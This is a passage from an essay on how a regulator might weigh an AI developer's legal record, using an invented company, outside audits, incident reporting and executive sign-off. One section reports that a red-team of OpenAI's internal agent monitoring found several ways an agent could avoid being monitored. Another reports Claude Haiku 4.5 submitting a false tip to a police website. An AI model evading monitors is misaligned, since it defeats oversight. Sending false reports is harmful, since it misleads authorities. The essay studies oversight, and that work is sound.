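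| Management | Everyone involved has left | The chief executive or board took part | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Repair | An outsider has confirmed it | None | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted total, out of 24 | | | 16 | 9 | 4 |

Suppose any matter scoring more than half the maximum leads to independent checks, and anything lower leads only to disclosure. The privacy settlement scores above half, so an outside auditor would compare a sample of the statements in Cedar's safety reports with its test results and incident logs. This check suits the violation, since Cedar apparently told customers something about its training data that one of its managers knew was untrue. Cedar could still release a model that passed its tests.

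Cedar would file a short description of each of the other two cases and update it when something changed. Losing the appeal would raise the monopoly ruling's score only to 10. But if the judge had also found that Cedar destroyed evidence, the regulator would have to score that conduct separately, and Cedar would do much worse.

These numbers are invented, and a different weighting changes the result. Suppose the regulator worries most about acting on unproven claims, so it counts the first factor three times and every other factor once. The maximum is still 24. The privacy settlement now scores 14, the monopoly ruling 13 and the tax dispute 4, so the monopoly ruling leads to checks as well. If Cedar then lost its appeal, that ruling would rise to 16, and the regulator would count a contract dispute more heavily against the company than a false promise.

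A regulator that counted only final court findings would go further and ignore all three matters. That rule is a sensible safeguard when a company might lose its permission, but it is stricter than necessary when the consequence is a few weeks of an auditor's time.

The method needs two fixed rules. First, the regulator should score each matter separately rather than add up the scores, since otherwise four honest tax disputes at 4 points each would equal the privacy settlement. Second, an accusation alone should never lead to more than disclosure. If a tax official alleged that Cedar had backdated its valuation, full marks for intent and similarity would raise the dispute from 4 points to 16 before a judge had reviewed it.

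Even so, two careful officials could disagree about whether Cedar's director "planned" a deception or just let one continue, but in giving scores they would at least have to say where they disagree.

### More direct evidence

Cedar's legal record is indirect evidence of whether its safety systems work. An outsider with enough access can inspect the systems themselves.

METR, which evaluates AI models and their safeguards, published an example of outside testing in October 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had deep access for three weeks to test how OpenAI monitored the AI agents it used internally. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring, and that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *How we detect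 frontier model misalignment* (2026) says the company now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

Three weeks of testing was far more useful for judging OpenAI's competence than its legal record, which contained no sign of these gaps. The gaps don't suggest that OpenAI was dishonest, since a company can mean well and still monitor the wrong things.

But OpenAI gave the researchers access, and a company with something to hide might not. If a regulator held every discovered gap against the developer, the next developer would have good reason to refuse access. The regulator would do better to count only the gaps that a developer fails to fix. The results also date quickly. METR described the system as of 21 July, and OpenAI had changed part of it by the time the findings came out.

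Incident reports can reveal weaknesses too. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but they called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

The incident shows that compliance with the law may reveal little about a developer. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that takes two months to notice one can still report it on time. The deadline also covers only critical safety incidents, and a spam tip presumably is not one. Anthropic could therefore have obeyed the California law and still been slow to notice what its model had done.

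A regulator could learn more by asking when each incident happened, when the developer noticed it, and when the developer told someone. A long delay in noticing suggests poor monitoring, while a long delay between noticing and telling someone may mean that the developer was reluctant to admit the problem, which is closer to dishonesty. The regulator would also need occasional outside tests, because a developer that never notices its incidents would have none to report.

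A developer's record of keeping its commitments is harder to use, because the leading developers have revised several of their pledges. How a developer drops a pledge may be more informative than the fact that it does. Outsiders can object in time if the developer announces and explains the change before acting. Launching a model first and quietly editing the policy afterwards resembles Cedar's false promise, although it may be legal.

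### What a legal record adds

A legal record has an advantage over most safety evidence because the developer did not write it. In a contested case, an opponent who can demand documents has searched for the most damaging evidence, and the company has had a chance to respond. Cedar would probably not have released its product director's emails voluntarily.

In the earlier invented example of 100 developers, ten had deceived a regulator, and six of those ten were careless about safety. Suppose one of the ten publishes a reassuring safety report, as 80 percent of careless developers and 95 percent of careful ones would. The chance that this developer is careless falls only from 60 to about 56 percent, so the estimate still depends mostly on the old deception.

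Suppose instead that the developer that lied passes a thorough outside audit, which 10 percent of careless developers and 90 percent of careful ones would pass. The chance that it is careless then falls to about 14 percent, which is lower than the 20 percent for a developer the regulator knows nothing about.

Audits of frontier developers are not yet that reliable, and few developers have had one with METR's level of access. Until that changes, regulators will often have only a developer's own account to go on. They can use a record of deception to decide whose account to check first, which is useful when they have few auditors. As direct evidence improves, the record should count for less.

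### Testing the managers instead

A regulator could also examine the records of the people who sign the safety reports. The evidence that past misconduct predicts future misconduct is stronger for individuals than for companies. Looking at individuals also avoids blaming a young laboratory for what its parent company did years ago in another business.

The CFPB's register offers a model for choosing which executive should attest. According to Mondaq's *CFPB Issues Final Rule Creating Registry to Identify Nonbank Repeat Offenders* (2024), this had to be the highest-ranking executive whose duties included compliance, who knew the company's systems for obeying the order, and who controlled its efforts to do so. The register would have published the executive's name and title but kept the written statements confidential.

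In an AI company, the head of safety may know the test results while the chief executive decides when to launch, so both should probably sign. If only the head of safety signs, the company can blame someone who could not have stopped the launch.

Requiring executives to sign may also encourage them to stay ignorant. The CFPB's rule made them report only the breaches they knew about, so signing was safer for those who knew less. The rule partly addressed this by requiring companies to give the executive access to relevant documents and requiring the executive to describe how they had reviewed the company's conduct. An AI regulator could ask signatories which incident logs they had read and whether any of their staff had disagreed with the report.

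Suppose Cedar's product director, who knew about the false promise, now signs its safety reports. The regulator could require Cedar to appoint someone else to sign them, which would be easy and would deal with her directly. If she moved to Alder, the regulator could ask the same of Alder without counting Cedar's settlement against the whole company. She should have a chance to answer first, since she may not have been a party to the settlement and may never have been able to defend herself.

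Replacing the director would not help much if a bonus for launching on time had caused the violation, and the six-factor score partly reflects this. If the director and everyone else involved left, the privacy settlement's score would fall from 16 points to 14, and the outside checks would continue. If an auditor also confirmed that Cedar had stopped using customers' files and removed whatever had encouraged the practice, the score would fall to 12, and the checks would end.
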